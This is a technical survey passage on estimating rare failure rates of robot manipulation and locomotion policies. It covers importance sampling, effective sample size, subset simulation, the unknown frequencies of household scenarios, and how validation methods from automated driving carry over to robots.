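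*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) studies five problems with 40 to 202 random inputs and true failure rates of 6 to 10 in 10,000. Fitting ordinary mixtures of normal distributions with the cross-entropy method gave estimates that were more than 99% too low on all five problems and almost identical from trial to trial. With mixtures that assume failures vary in only a few directions, the average error was within 3% on four problems. On the fifth, the F-16, the estimate was still 49% too low on average, after about 69,000 rollouts per trial. Random testing with that many rollouts would have found about 42 failures and had a relative error of about 15%.

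A modest random test is therefore a useful check. In the F-16 problem, 10,000 random rollouts would produce about six failures, while estimates from the worst proposals implied almost none. A test of that size is too small for a policy that fails once in a million attempts. The best protection then is to run several kinds of search first and give each kind of failure they find its own proposal.

Arief and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, an upper bound on the probability of failure. They learn a region that contains every failure and estimate the probability of that region. The bound requires that if a disturbance makes the policy fail, every more extreme one does too. Pushes on a walking robot may roughly satisfy this condition, but a gripper might hit a mug's handle when the mug is 1 cm out of place and miss it at 2 cm.

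### Weights over long rollouts

Even a proposal that covers every failure can give poor estimates when a rollout has many steps, because the weights multiply across steps. If the proposal shifts a normally distributed disturbance by 0.22 standard deviations at each step, the average squared weight is 1.05 for one step, 2.7 over 20 steps, and about 17,000 over 200 steps. After 200 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the typical weight is below 0.01, so a few rollouts with enormous weights make up most of the average.

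A state-dependent proposal can reduce this problem by changing the disturbances only when they matter. At every other step it can match the nominal distribution, which leaves the weight unchanged. If a proposal shifts only 20 of the 200 steps, the figure is 2.7 again. On the F-16, SPAIS mostly increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up.

Testers can also limit the weights by drawing some scenarios from the nominal distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If a tenth of all scenarios come from the nominal distribution, and the tester computes weights against the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. In the worked example, this raises the number of rollouts needed from 450 to at most about 510. Mixing doesn't help find missed failures, because about 50 ordinary rollouts will almost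 never contain one. Corso, Kim and colleagues saw no improvement from mixing on the pendulum.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard for robots. A trained model scores the risk of each candidate, for example each of 10,000 patches of terrain for a four-legged robot. The program samples the risky candidates more often but spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all of them. If it samples this way at every step, the safeguard limits only the weight of each step. These weights multiply, so with a limit of 10 per step, the weight of a 20-step rollout could still reach $10^{20}$. He and colleagues warn about such products. To limit the weight of the whole rollout, the tester has to decide once, at the start, whether to draw all of the rollout's disturbances from the nominal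 distribution.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For a failure rate, the sums in the effective sample size should cover only the failing rollouts. In the worked example, harmless rollouts with small disturbances have the largest weights, but they add nothing to the estimate. In random testing every weight is 1, so the effective sample size is the number of failures found.

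Ten failures with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 10. If nine have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.01, the ESS is about 1.2, and a tester who missed the scenario with the largest weight would get an estimate 92% lower. In the worked example, 450 rollouts give about 225 failures with an ESS of about 82. The relative error is roughly $\sqrt{1/\text{ESS} - 1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts, which gives the expected 10%.

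A low value usually means that the policy fails in a scenario that is much more common in use than in the test, so the tester should look at the rollout with the largest weight and move the proposal towards it. That failure may also be the one most worth fixing.

The effective sample size is more useful for rejecting a bad proposal than for showing that an estimate is accurate, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) cautions. In the example with the missed failures below −3.5, it would still be about 82, because the formula uses only the weights of scenarios that the tester drew. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) also argues that the formula's derivation relies on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard the formula as even a reasonable approximation.

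### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids importance weights by splitting a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. In the mug task, where the policy fails about once in 5,000 rollouts, it would work as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and find the grip margin that separates the worst tenth from the rest, about 3.2 newtons.
2. Change each of those 100 scenarios slightly, several times over, to produce 900 more with margins below 3.2 newtons.
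3. Find the worst tenth of the new thousand, which lies below about 1.7 newtons, and repeat. The next limit is about 0.6 newtons.
4. In the last thousand, about 200 scenarios have a margin below zero and are failures.

The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, after 3,700 rollouts. By Beck and Zuev's formula, random testing would need about 800 times as many rollouts for the same accuracy when the failure rate is one in a million, but only about 11 times as many for the mug task.

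The method works with many variables, which suits long sequences of disturbances, and no single rollout can dominate the result through its weight. But like the cross-entropy method, it needs a graded score, and it can miss a failure region if none of the early scenarios lead towards it. Like importance sampling, it also needs the nominal distribution, because it accepts or rejects each change to a scenario partly by comparing how likely the old and new values are in deployment.

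## The missing record of how often household scenes occur

Testers of household robots mostly have to guess the nominal distribution (how often each scenario occurs in real use), and a wrong guess can distort the estimated failure rate even if the oracle judges every rollout correctly.

Suppose a policy drops 20% of wet mugs and 0.1% of dry ones, and the tester has run enough rollouts to be sure of both figures. If $w$ is the share of mugs that are wet, the overall failure rate is

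$$0.2\,w + 0.001\,(1-w)$$

The drop rate is 0.12% if one mug in a thousand is wet and 1.1% if one in twenty is. A robot that puts away 20 mugs a day would drop one about every six weeks at the first rate and every four or five days at the second. The test results are the same either way, so running more rollouts would not help determine which rate is right.

In *ROBOGATE*, for example, Kim tested a scripted controller with the same arm and simulator on two sets of 10,000 runs. It succeeded in 33.3% of runs when the parameters covered their whole ranges and in 63.9% when Kim concentrated on the boundary between success and failure. The pooled rate Kim reports, 48.6%, is the average of the two because the sets were the same size.

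*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a task as an instruction, a rule for success and a distribution of starting states. By that definition, Kim measured success on two different tasks, and neither is necessarily the one a factory would need.

### What a tester would have to know

For the mug task, the tester would need to know how often each of these occurs:

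- objects: mugs without handles, very heavy mugs, glasses that look like mugs
- states: wet, greasy, half full, stacked inside another mug
- layouts: how high the shelf is, how full it is, and where people leave mugs
- requests: which words people use, and how often they ask for something the robot can't do
- interventions: how often someone bumps the arm, takes the mug or moves a chair into the way

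The tester would also need to know which of these occur together. Suppose 5% of mugs are wet and 10% are in dim light. If the two are unrelated, 0.5% of mugs are both. If the household washes up only after dinner with the lights low, the figure could be 5%. A policy that drops 60% of wet mugs in dim light would drop 0.3% of all mugs in the first case and 3% in the second.

Describing how often every combination of six yes-or-no conditions occurs takes six probabilities if the conditions are independent and 63 if they are not. For twenty conditions that are not independent, it takes about a million. The probabilities also differ between homes, since a family with a dishwasher may hardly ever hand the robot a wet mug. No published study seems to have measured how often these combinations occur in kitchens, laundry or general household work.

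### Ranges, training data and invented scenes

The most common substitute is to give each variable a range and sample it evenly. This treats extreme values as if they were as common as ordinary ones, and what counts as even depends on the scale. Kim sampled friction evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 1.2, so half the runs had friction below about 0.24. Sampling evenly on a linear scale would have put only 17% of runs below that value.

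Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, gave equal weight to every combination of object position, camera view and table height (1, 2 or 3 inches above the robot's platform). Equal weights make sense for studying a policy, but they don't reflect how often each height occurs in a home, where a kitchen counter usually stays at one height.

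A second substitute is the training data. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the tester has a sample of camera images from the nominal distribution, which can come from the policy's own training set. But training sets mostly contain successful demonstrations in scenes that someone prepared, so they probably include too few spills, interruptions and badly placed objects. Testing on similar scenes makes a policy look more reliable than it is. According to *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the test scenes in the original LIBERO benchmark closely resemble its training scenes.

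*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) proves bounds on the errors of a program that predicts robot failures, but the bounds hold only for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the program's training environments. They would not apply if the program was trained in laboratory kitchens and the robot was then sold to families with toddlers.

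Designed or generated scenes offer more variety. *RoboCasa365* (2026) provides 365 tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. Weighting every task equally would count a yearly job as much as a daily one. Scenes written by language models don't follow real frequencies either.

### Asking people and recording them

RoboArena's ranking model sorts the evaluators' comparisons into hidden groups of tasks and estimates each group's share from the comparisons. These shares reflect which tabletop tasks robotics researchers chose to test with the objects they had to hand. This is less of a problem for ranking policies, which was the goal of Atreya and colleagues, than it would be for estimating a failure rate.

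*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) surveyed 1,461 people in the United States about which of roughly 2,000 activities, taken from time-use surveys and WikiHow articles, they would like robots to do. The 909 most wanted, plus 91 from an earlier benchmark, became its 1,000 activities. This ranking doesn't show how often each activity occurs, since people may badly want a robot to clean the oven twice a year and not care whether it puts away the mugs they use every day.

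The American Time Use Survey, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has run every year since 2003, records what people do and for how long. As *Why Automate This?* (2025) describes, one broad category covers cleaning, laundry, food preparation, yard care and vehicle repair, with more detailed codes inside it. The survey doesn't record how many mugs someone used during half an hour of food preparation, or whether any of them was wet.

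Another survey, *Robots in Family Routines* (2024), asked families to rate how often their routines happened. Most ratings fell between 3.5 and 4, so they barely separate common routines from rare ones. They also depend on the families' memories.

Petrich, Jin and colleagues (2021) seem to have made the closest published attempt to count household tasks directly, in *Assistive arm and hand manipulation*. They looked at more than 30 datasets of people's daily activities and found that most did not sample objects and tasks in a statistically sound way. They took daily task frequencies from two of the datasets, one recorded with sensors built into household objects and the other with cameras that three people wore for 79 days in total.

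The sensors recorded people opening or closing doors, cabinets and drawers 94 times a day. The worn cameras took only two pictures a minute and missed many of these quick movements. For eating and drinking, the cameras gave 8.8 occasions a day and the sensors 4.4. The sensors counted turning a tap on and turning it off as two hand washings, so Petrich and colleagues used the camera figure of 4.7 a day. Since the two methods differ by a factor of two on eating and drinking, their counts of rarer events will probably be worse.

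Even so, a 79-day recording could distinguish the two cases in the opening example, provided the camera could see that a mug was wet. At 8.8 occasions a day, it would contain about 700 occasions. If each involved one mug, there would be fewer than one wet mug on average if 0.1% of mugs were wet, and about 35 if 5% were. Three people are still too few to represent other households.

More detailed recordings cover fewer people or less time. Bullock, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Grasp Frequency and Usage in Daily Household and Machine Shop Tasks*, put head-mounted cameras on two housekeepers and two machinists at work. According to the survey *Datasets on object manipulation and interaction* (2016), the dataset has 27.7 hours of video and 18,210 grasps labelled by grasp type, object and task. A tester could use the labels to learn which objects the housekeepers picked up most often. But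 professional housekeepers work differently from a family at breakfast, and a person's grasps don't show what people would ask a robot to do.

### Logs from robots in use

Once a company has robots in homes, it can record what they encounter. This is the most direct evidence, but it isn't available until the first robots are sold, and the first buyers may have unusually large or tidy homes.

The robot's own failures also affect the log. If the robot keeps dropping wet mugs, the owner may start drying them first or stop asking. The share of wet mugs in the log then falls, and so does the failure rate, although the policy has not changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes similar gaps in records of how people use language models: important groups of tasks may be rare, privacy rules limit what developers can use, and user feedback may be selective.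 Cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms would make the privacy problem more serious.

### Results that do not depend on the mix

A tester can avoid choosing a distribution by reporting a failure rate for each condition. In the opening example, the tester would publish the 20% and the 0.1% separately. A buyer who washes up by hand and one who owns a dishwasher can each work out their own overall rate, and the published figures stay valid if their habits change.

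Liao and colleagues mapped how well physical robots perform under different combinations of conditions, using more than 700 trials for each of three tasks. They scored each trial on a scale (for example, from 0 to 10) and fitted surrogate models that predict the score for each combination. With a budget of 100 trials, running each trial under the conditions expected to be most informative typically saved at least 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing.

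This works for three variables, but a map of every condition in a home would be enormous. Each condition also has to be defined narrowly. "Wet" could describe a mug with a few drops on it or one straight from soapy water. If the policy drops 5% of the first kind and 60% of the second, the 20% drop rate for wet mugs depends on a mix that nobody reported.

Per-condition failure rates also show which frequencies are worth measuring. If a policy does equally well in bright and dim light, the share of dim evenings has no effect on its overall failure rate. In the opening example, each extra percentage point of wet mugs adds about 0.2 points to the failure rate, so it is worth measuring how often mugs are wet. A team could search for failures first and then ask a few hundred households about the handful of conditions that affect the failure rate, which is much easier than recording everything that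 happens in a home.

Sagar and colleagues instead rank conditions without estimating how often the policy fails in them. Majumdar and colleagues treat ranking conditions and predicting absolute success rates as separate problems. They edit ordinary camera images to show changes such as a different table height, then measure how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. On the real robot, changing the table height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by had almost no effect, and their method correctly predicted that the table height would matter more. Across twelve changes, its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another.

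A ranking of conditions helps to decide what to test next, but deciding what to fix first also requires knowing how common each condition is. If a policy drops wet mugs 20% of the time, and wet mugs occur in one of every thousand attempts, those drops make up 0.02% of all attempts. If it drops white mugs on white shelves only 2% of the time, but that scene occurs in 10% of attempts, it causes ten times as many failures.

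### Worst cases over plausible distributions

If the tester can't specify one distribution, they can specify a set of plausible ones and report the resulting range of failure rates. If between 0.1% and 5% of mugs are wet, the overall failure rate is between 0.12% and 1.1%, and a cautious buyer would use 1.1%.

Such ranges can be too wide to be useful. *Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) found that, in an engineering problem set by NASA's Langley research centre, the probability of violating at least one requirement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.82, given the distributions and parameter values that were still plausible.

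Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, define the set by its distance from the simulated distribution. They wanted to choose which version of a humanoid's walking policy to put on the real robot. They start from the distribution $q$ of states in simulation and find the distribution $\rho$ with the worst average performance, subject to

$$\sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k$$

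where the tester chooses $k$. If performance is simply success or failure, and $P$ is the failure rate in simulation, the worst case works out at

$$P + \sqrt{k\,P\,(1-P)}$$

With $k = 0.1$, a simulated failure rate of 0.12% becomes 1.2%, close to the upper figure for the mugs. A rate of one in 10,000 becomes 0.33%, 33 times higher. The rarer the failure, the more the result depends on $k$, and choosing $k$ well would require knowing how much real use differs from the simulation.

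Khor and Weng's limit also keeps $\rho$ within $k$ of $q$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, but it excludes some distributions that a limit on the divergence alone would allow. Including those distributions would raise the 0.12% to about 3.9%.

For rare failures, the worst case rises whenever the simulated failure rate $P$ rises, so both rank policies in the same order. The two orders can differ only for graded measures such as a training reward. Reweighting also can't add conditions missing from the simulation, such as wet mugs if every simulated mug was dry.

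Software testers, who have dealt with this problem for longer, call the nominal distribution an operational profile. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes it as difficult, if not impossible, to know exactly before release. A testing plan that is best for one profile can be bad for another, so the paper recommends plans that do reasonably well across many. For the mugs, this would mean running enough rollouts with both wet and dry mugs to estimate the failure rate for each well, whatever the mix is.

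### Updating the estimate from use

Ranges can shrink as data come in. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for this in a study of systems built from several language models. If $m$ of $M$ logged cases were of a certain kind, the expected share of that kind lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is the weight the tester gives to beliefs held before seeing any data. With $s = 2$, the opening example gives these ranges:

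| Mugs logged | Wet mugs among them | Expected share of wet mugs | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–100% | 0.1–20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0–2.0% | 0.10–0.49% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10–0.30% | 0.12–0.16% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.10–0.12% | 0.120–0.124% |

These ranges cover uncertainty about the starting beliefs but not sampling error. One wet mug in a sample of 1,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of almost 0.5%, which would put the failure rate at about 0.19%.

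The formula also treats every mug as independent evidence, although 1,000 mugs from one kitchen provide little evidence about other kitchens. Tunctürk and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran three language models ten times each on web pages about nine chemicals. They acknowledge that their 267 usable results might be equivalent to as few as nine independent ones.

The paper assumed that 20% of cases were of the simpler kind instead of applying the formula to a real log. With that share fixed, the range for the system's failure rate was 0.026 wide, and letting the share vary from 5% to 35% widened it to 0.038. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from having too few tests. In the mug example, by contrast, the test results are settled and only the mix is unknown.

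A log is useful only if someone can sort its entries into the tested conditions. Tunctürk and colleagues split their cases by the number of hazard statements in an official record. That is the answer the system is supposed to find, so they would need another feature to sort new cases. A household robot would similarly need to detect that a mug was wet, from its cameras or from slipping at the fingertips. If it recognises wet mugs only when it drops them, the log will leave out the wet mugs it handled safely.

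### What a factory cell records

A factory cell is a workstation where a robot does one job, often behind a fence. Its control system typically logs the type of each part and counts the cycles, so engineers can calculate much of the nominal distribution. Suppose a cell handles three parts:

| Part | Failure rate in tests | Share this month | Share next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 0.01% | 70% | 40% |
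| Housing | 0.05% | 25% | 20% |
| Shaft | 0.4% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Engineers can calculate from the production schedule, before the month begins, that the overall rate will more than quadruple. A home has no such schedule for how often a robot will encounter wet mugs.

Factories also collect evidence faster. A cell that runs around the clock at one cycle every 10 seconds completes 30,000 cycles in three and a half days, while a household robot that puts away 20 mugs a day would take about four years to put away 30,000.

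But the log leaves out some conditions that matter, such as oil on a part, worn finger pads or a part lying at an odd angle in its bin. Someone has to measure these separately, which is feasible when the cell handles three kinds of part. An engineer could weigh a batch of parts and measure their friction against the gripper instead of using Kim's assumed ranges. Kim's 92% pass mark would also mean more with measured values, because the result depends on which parts and conditions are tested.

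Some workplaces that do household-like work keep counts of it. Staff at a hospital laundry may count the sheets and towels they wash each day, and canteen staff may count the mugs they serve. Testers could estimate a failure rate there sooner than in private homes, but the result would apply only to that kind of workplace.

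## Moving validation methods from automated driving to robots

Researchers testing automated cars have a record of ordinary use that household robotics lacks. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, one research programme recorded 34.9 million miles of everyday driving by 2,842 vehicles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses these recordings and a smaller dataset to calculate how often a driver at a given speed and distance from other cars brakes, accelerates or changes lane. It then simulates a highway where the manoeuvres of all the surrounding cars are chosen at random according to those frequencies. An automated car on this highway should meet cut-ins and sudden braking about as often as it would on a real one.

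### How a learned tester saves test drives

Dangerous events in driving are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. It gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from. Testing a car's safety in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles.

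Importance sampling is the obvious remedy, but its weights multiply over every car and time step. Feng and colleagues avoid most of this multiplication by changing the traffic only at a few critical moments. They point out that 91.5% of deaths in US vehicle crashes in 2018 came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles, so a tester rarely needs to control more than one other car. At each moment, their program finds the neighbouring car that could most easily cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would do it. At the critical moments, it makes that manoeuvre more likely. Everything else follows the recorded frequencies, so only the altered moments have weights other than 1.

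The 2021 work used hand-written rules to decide when to intervene. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a neural network that sets the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre at each moment. The network's training reward is zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty when the crash has a larger importance weight. The network therefore scores best when it makes crashes likely in roughly the same proportions as in ordinary traffic.

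If the network trains only on drives it controlled, it can improve its score under this reward by avoiding crashes with large weights, and the estimated crash rate then leaves those crashes out. Feng and colleagues saw such an underestimate in their experiments and corrected it by collecting the training drives with a separate, fixed rule that performs the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

They also discarded the moments when the other cars' actions could not affect the chance of a crash. In a trial where the network controlled eight neighbouring cars, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas an identical network trained on all the data did not. Liu and Feng give a mathematical reason. If one training example in 1,000 is safety-critical, including the other 999 makes the training signal about 1,000 times noisier, under an assumption that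 holds roughly at the start of training. Discarding the moments that don't affect crash risk also links events that are far apart in time. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the automated car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into it.

### The reported speed-ups

Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Learned tester | Speed-up |
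|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m (simulated) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km (simulated) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashes about once in 6 million ordinary tests and once in 310 tests with the learned tester. That is 20,000 times as often, but testing is only 2,100 times faster because the crashes are weighted unequally in the estimate of the crash rate. The 91,000 tests with the learned tester contain about 290 crashes, which give an estimate no more precise than 30 crashes in ordinary traffic would.

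The test-track figures are much less meaningful. Even with the learned tester, realistic traffic would have required around 10,000 laps, more than a university group could easily drive, so Feng and colleagues switched to a simpler traffic model. A speed-up of one or two thousand times is a fairer summary. All the speed-ups also exclude the computation needed to train the tester, which used 500 processor cores. However, the same tester worked on a second simulated car without retraining.

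To check the weights, they ran 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic and found that crash rates, crash types and collision speeds agreed with the weighted results. At the crash rate they report, those tests would contain only about 37 crashes, enough to reveal a large error but not one of 20%. This is still a stronger check than those in most robot studies.

The group then used the same idea to train the car itself. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, and training on both improved the car's safety performance by 90% on the university's test track. The announcement doesn't give the crash counts behind that figure. Henry Liu, one of the researchers, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training a car to fix one fault later brings out another. To address this, the group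 trained a specialist driving policy that takes control only when the risk is high.

### What roads offer that kitchens do not

An automated car may drive itself only within its operational design domain, a set of conditions that its developers specify. *Leveraging LiDAR-Based Simulations to Quantify the Complexity of the Static Environment* describes cars that need no human supervision inside this domain and park themselves when the conditions no longer hold. Feng and colleagues' 2021 recordings cover an even narrower domain, highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second on dry roads in daylight. A fenced factory cell that handles three kinds of part is bounded in much the same way. A household robot could also stop when something unexpected happens, but its developers would first have to define what is expected in a home with people, pets and everyday objects.

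Car testers also describe scenarios in similar terms. One widely used model has six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Feng and colleagues reduced each driver's choices to 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. Each robot-arm study uses its own variables (*VLATest* has ten and *ROBOGATE* has a different eight), so nobody can compare their failure rates directly. The car studies varied only moving objects and road geometry, so their crash rates don't cover rain or fog.

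In a kitchen, the danger often comes from a condition present before the rollout starts, such as a wet mug. This is easier to handle in one respect, because a tester samples the condition only once and has no chain of importance weights to multiply. But a program that searches for the right moment to intervene is less useful here. It suits a walking robot better, since someone can push the robot at any step.

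Cars and robot arms differ most in how nearness to failure can be measured. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if they kept moving as they are. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds. The same calculation works for a truck or a cyclist. For an arm, the time to collision with a mug falls to zero in every successful grasp. It would be more useful to measure how close the grip is to slipping, but that depends on friction, which a camera can't measure. For walking robots, how far they are from tipping over is a good equivalent to time to collision.

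Car testers who measure time to collision also don't have to define correct driving. In the 2018 paper's example, a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, and it is debatable whether the car did anything wrong. Manipulation has many such cases, but no single measure that would let testers avoid judging them.

Simulators are easier to trust for traffic than for grasping. A traffic simulator mainly has to model the positions and speeds of other cars, and the test ends when cars collide. A grasping simulator has to model what happens after contact, where the physics is difficult. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) says that safety remains a problem for general-purpose robots because data on physical interaction are scarce.

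Feng and colleagues could also test a real car on an empty track by surrounding it with virtual traffic, whose positions it received by radio. The car's steering and braking were real, but a crash with a virtual vehicle caused no damage. This approach doesn't work for most manipulation because a robot can't lift a virtual mug. The car also didn't have to recognise other vehicles with its cameras, whereas camera images are the main source of trouble for many VLAs.

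The last difference is in the exposure data. Recorded traffic shows how often situations occur for cars, and production logs can do the same for many situations in a factory cell, but no comparable record exists for homes.

### The same method on robots

He and colleagues tested how well the approach transfers to robots in July 2026. Shuo Feng, who led the car studies, is one of the researchers, so this is the group's own extension of its method and not an independent check. Their procedure has five steps:

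1. Run the current policy in many scenarios and record which rollouts fail.
2. Train a small network on these records to give each scenario a risk score.
3. Collect new training data mainly from scenarios with high scores.
4. Train a copy of the policy, called the specialist, on these data. The program draws each example in proportion to its importance weight, so that common scenarios count about as much as they did in the original mix.
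5. Keep the original policy unchanged, and use a gate that gives control to the specialist when the risk score is above a threshold and to the original policy otherwise.

The risk score replaces time to collision. It ranks scenarios but isn't a probability of failure. For policies that imitate people, the failed rollouts train only the risk score, and human demonstrations supply the correct actions. The weights depend on how the program chose each scenario, not on the policy's action probabilities, which are hard to calculate for many VLAs.

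The gate is there because a specialist can get worse at ordinary situations. He and colleagues show this with a small classification problem, in which they trained two networks on batches of the same size. The first network's batch covered ten unusual regions and one ordinary region, and the second's covered one unusual region and ten ordinary ones. The first network was better on the nine unusual regions that the second had not trained on (77% correct against 45%) but worse on ordinary cases (71% against 92%). Weighting can't fix this because it can't add ordinary scenarios that the program never collected.

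The robot experiments covered five settings:

- a simulated four-legged Go2 crossing bumps and hollows
- a simulated arm in ManiSkill, which stacks a cube or inserts a peg while outside forces disturb it
- the LIBERO tasks
- 50 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin
- a physical arm that puts a banana on a plate, controlled by π0.5

The table gives failure rates. "Random data" means further training on scenarios collected without the risk score. For Go2 and ManiSkill, the table reports the best random-data result within a limited number of training rounds.

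| Setting | Original policy | Random data | Random data with gate | Specialist alone | Specialist with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (per 10,000) | 3.58 | 3.57 | 3.38 | – | 1.47 |
| ManiSkill | 5.84% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.68% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin | 14.40% | 20.70% | 14.00% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Physical arm | 11.15% | 18.05% | 8.53% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

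The last column is the lowest in every row, but the evidence behind it varies a great deal.

### Where the gains come from

The cleanest result is on ManiSkill, where the best threshold was zero, so the specialist was always in control and the gate had no effect. After 12 rounds of training with the same settings, the failure rate was 2.34% with guided data and 3.36% with random data, each measured over 50,000 rollouts. This gap is far too large to be chance in the test rollouts. Nearly all of it came from peg insertion, where the rates were 2.91% and 4.77%. For cube stacking they were 1.77% and 1.94%, a difference that could be chance. Random data achieved most of the overall improvement, because the initial failure rate of 5.84% was high enough for random collection to find many failures.

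Go2 is the only setting with truly rare failures. Random data didn't help there. The failure rate was 3.57 per 10,000 rollouts after one round, then 3.99 and 3.89. The curse of rarity would predict this, since a random rollout fails only once in about 2,800. Six rounds of guided training, with the gate, lowered the rate to 2.43. He and colleagues then lowered the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, using separate validation rollouts to choose it, and the rate fell to 1.47 with no further training. The threshold change accounts for 45% of the total reduction. The guided and random versions also used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

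Even the final Go2 system introduced new failures. In paired tests that oversampled risky terrain, it succeeded in 681 rollouts where the original had failed but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

On LIBERO and RoboTwin, the specialist alone did worse than the original policy, so the improvement depends on the gate. On LIBERO, the guided specialist outperformed the random-data version with a gate by 0.28 percentage points, or about 17 failures in 6,000 rollouts, but the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.67, which includes zero. The random-data version did better on one of the four groups of tasks. The improvement over the original policy is better supported, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.82.

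In RoboTwin, the gate switched control to the specialist in 124 of 1,000 rollouts. Switching fixed 19 failures and caused 8 new ones, a net gain of 11. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.052, but it assumes the rollouts are independent, and they come from only 50 tasks. With the same threshold, the policy trained on random data fixed 16 failures and caused 13 new ones.

Both of these gates also need information that a real robot wouldn't have. They calculate the risk from the simulator's exact description of the starting scene, 92 numbers in LIBERO and 437 in RoboTwin, while the policies work from camera images. A team that moved the RoboTwin specialist to a physical robot without replacing the gate could expect more failures than with the original policy.

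On the physical arm, the gate uses eight coordinates that a program extracts from the first camera image by finding the colours of the banana and the plate. This shows that a gate can work without a simulator, but only for one banana and one plate. The risk score was trained on 99 rollouts, with none held back to check it, and the same score was then used to guide data collection, operate the gate and choose the test scenarios.

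The physical failure rates come from 50 unequally weighted scenes, with an effective sample size of 12.44. That figure covers both successes and failures, so the confidence intervals are a better guide to precision. They run from 6.2% to 16.7% for the original policy and from 1.3% to 6.6% for the gated specialist. The gated specialist's advantage over random data with a gate is 4.81 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 9.90. He and colleagues did not run the gated system on the arm. They ran the original policy and the specialist in the same 50 scenes, then calculated which result the gate would have selected. This is reasonable for a gate that decides once, before the robot moves, but a direct trial would be more convincing.

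Surprisingly, training the random-data control on a hundred more demonstrations raised its estimated failure rate from 11% to 18%, which makes the specialist look better by comparison. The increase may be due to chance or to the extra training, and nobody repeated the training with a different random seed to check.

No experiment trained without the importance weights or kept the first risk score throughout, so the results show what the whole procedure achieved but not whether the weights helped. The LIBERO risk score also needed 40,000 extra simulated scenes, which plain training on random data did not.

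### Whether the whole method transfers or only the search

These results may mean that the methods carry over. The same loop reduced failures on a walking robot and on arms, with policies trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation. A risk score learned from outcomes replaced time to collision, so the lack of a natural measure of nearness to failure may matter less than it first seems. On Go2, the method still worked at a failure rate where random data had stopped helping.

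Another interpretation is that only the search method carries over to robots. A tester can use a risk score to find failures anywhere, but the weights only restore the mix of scenarios that someone chose as the target. In the car studies, that target came from millions of miles of recorded traffic. He and colleagues instead spread the bumps evenly over a grid of sizes and positions, and the forces over a grid of strengths and directions. Their rate of 1.47 failures per 10,000 applies to those grids, not to the ground in any real workplace.

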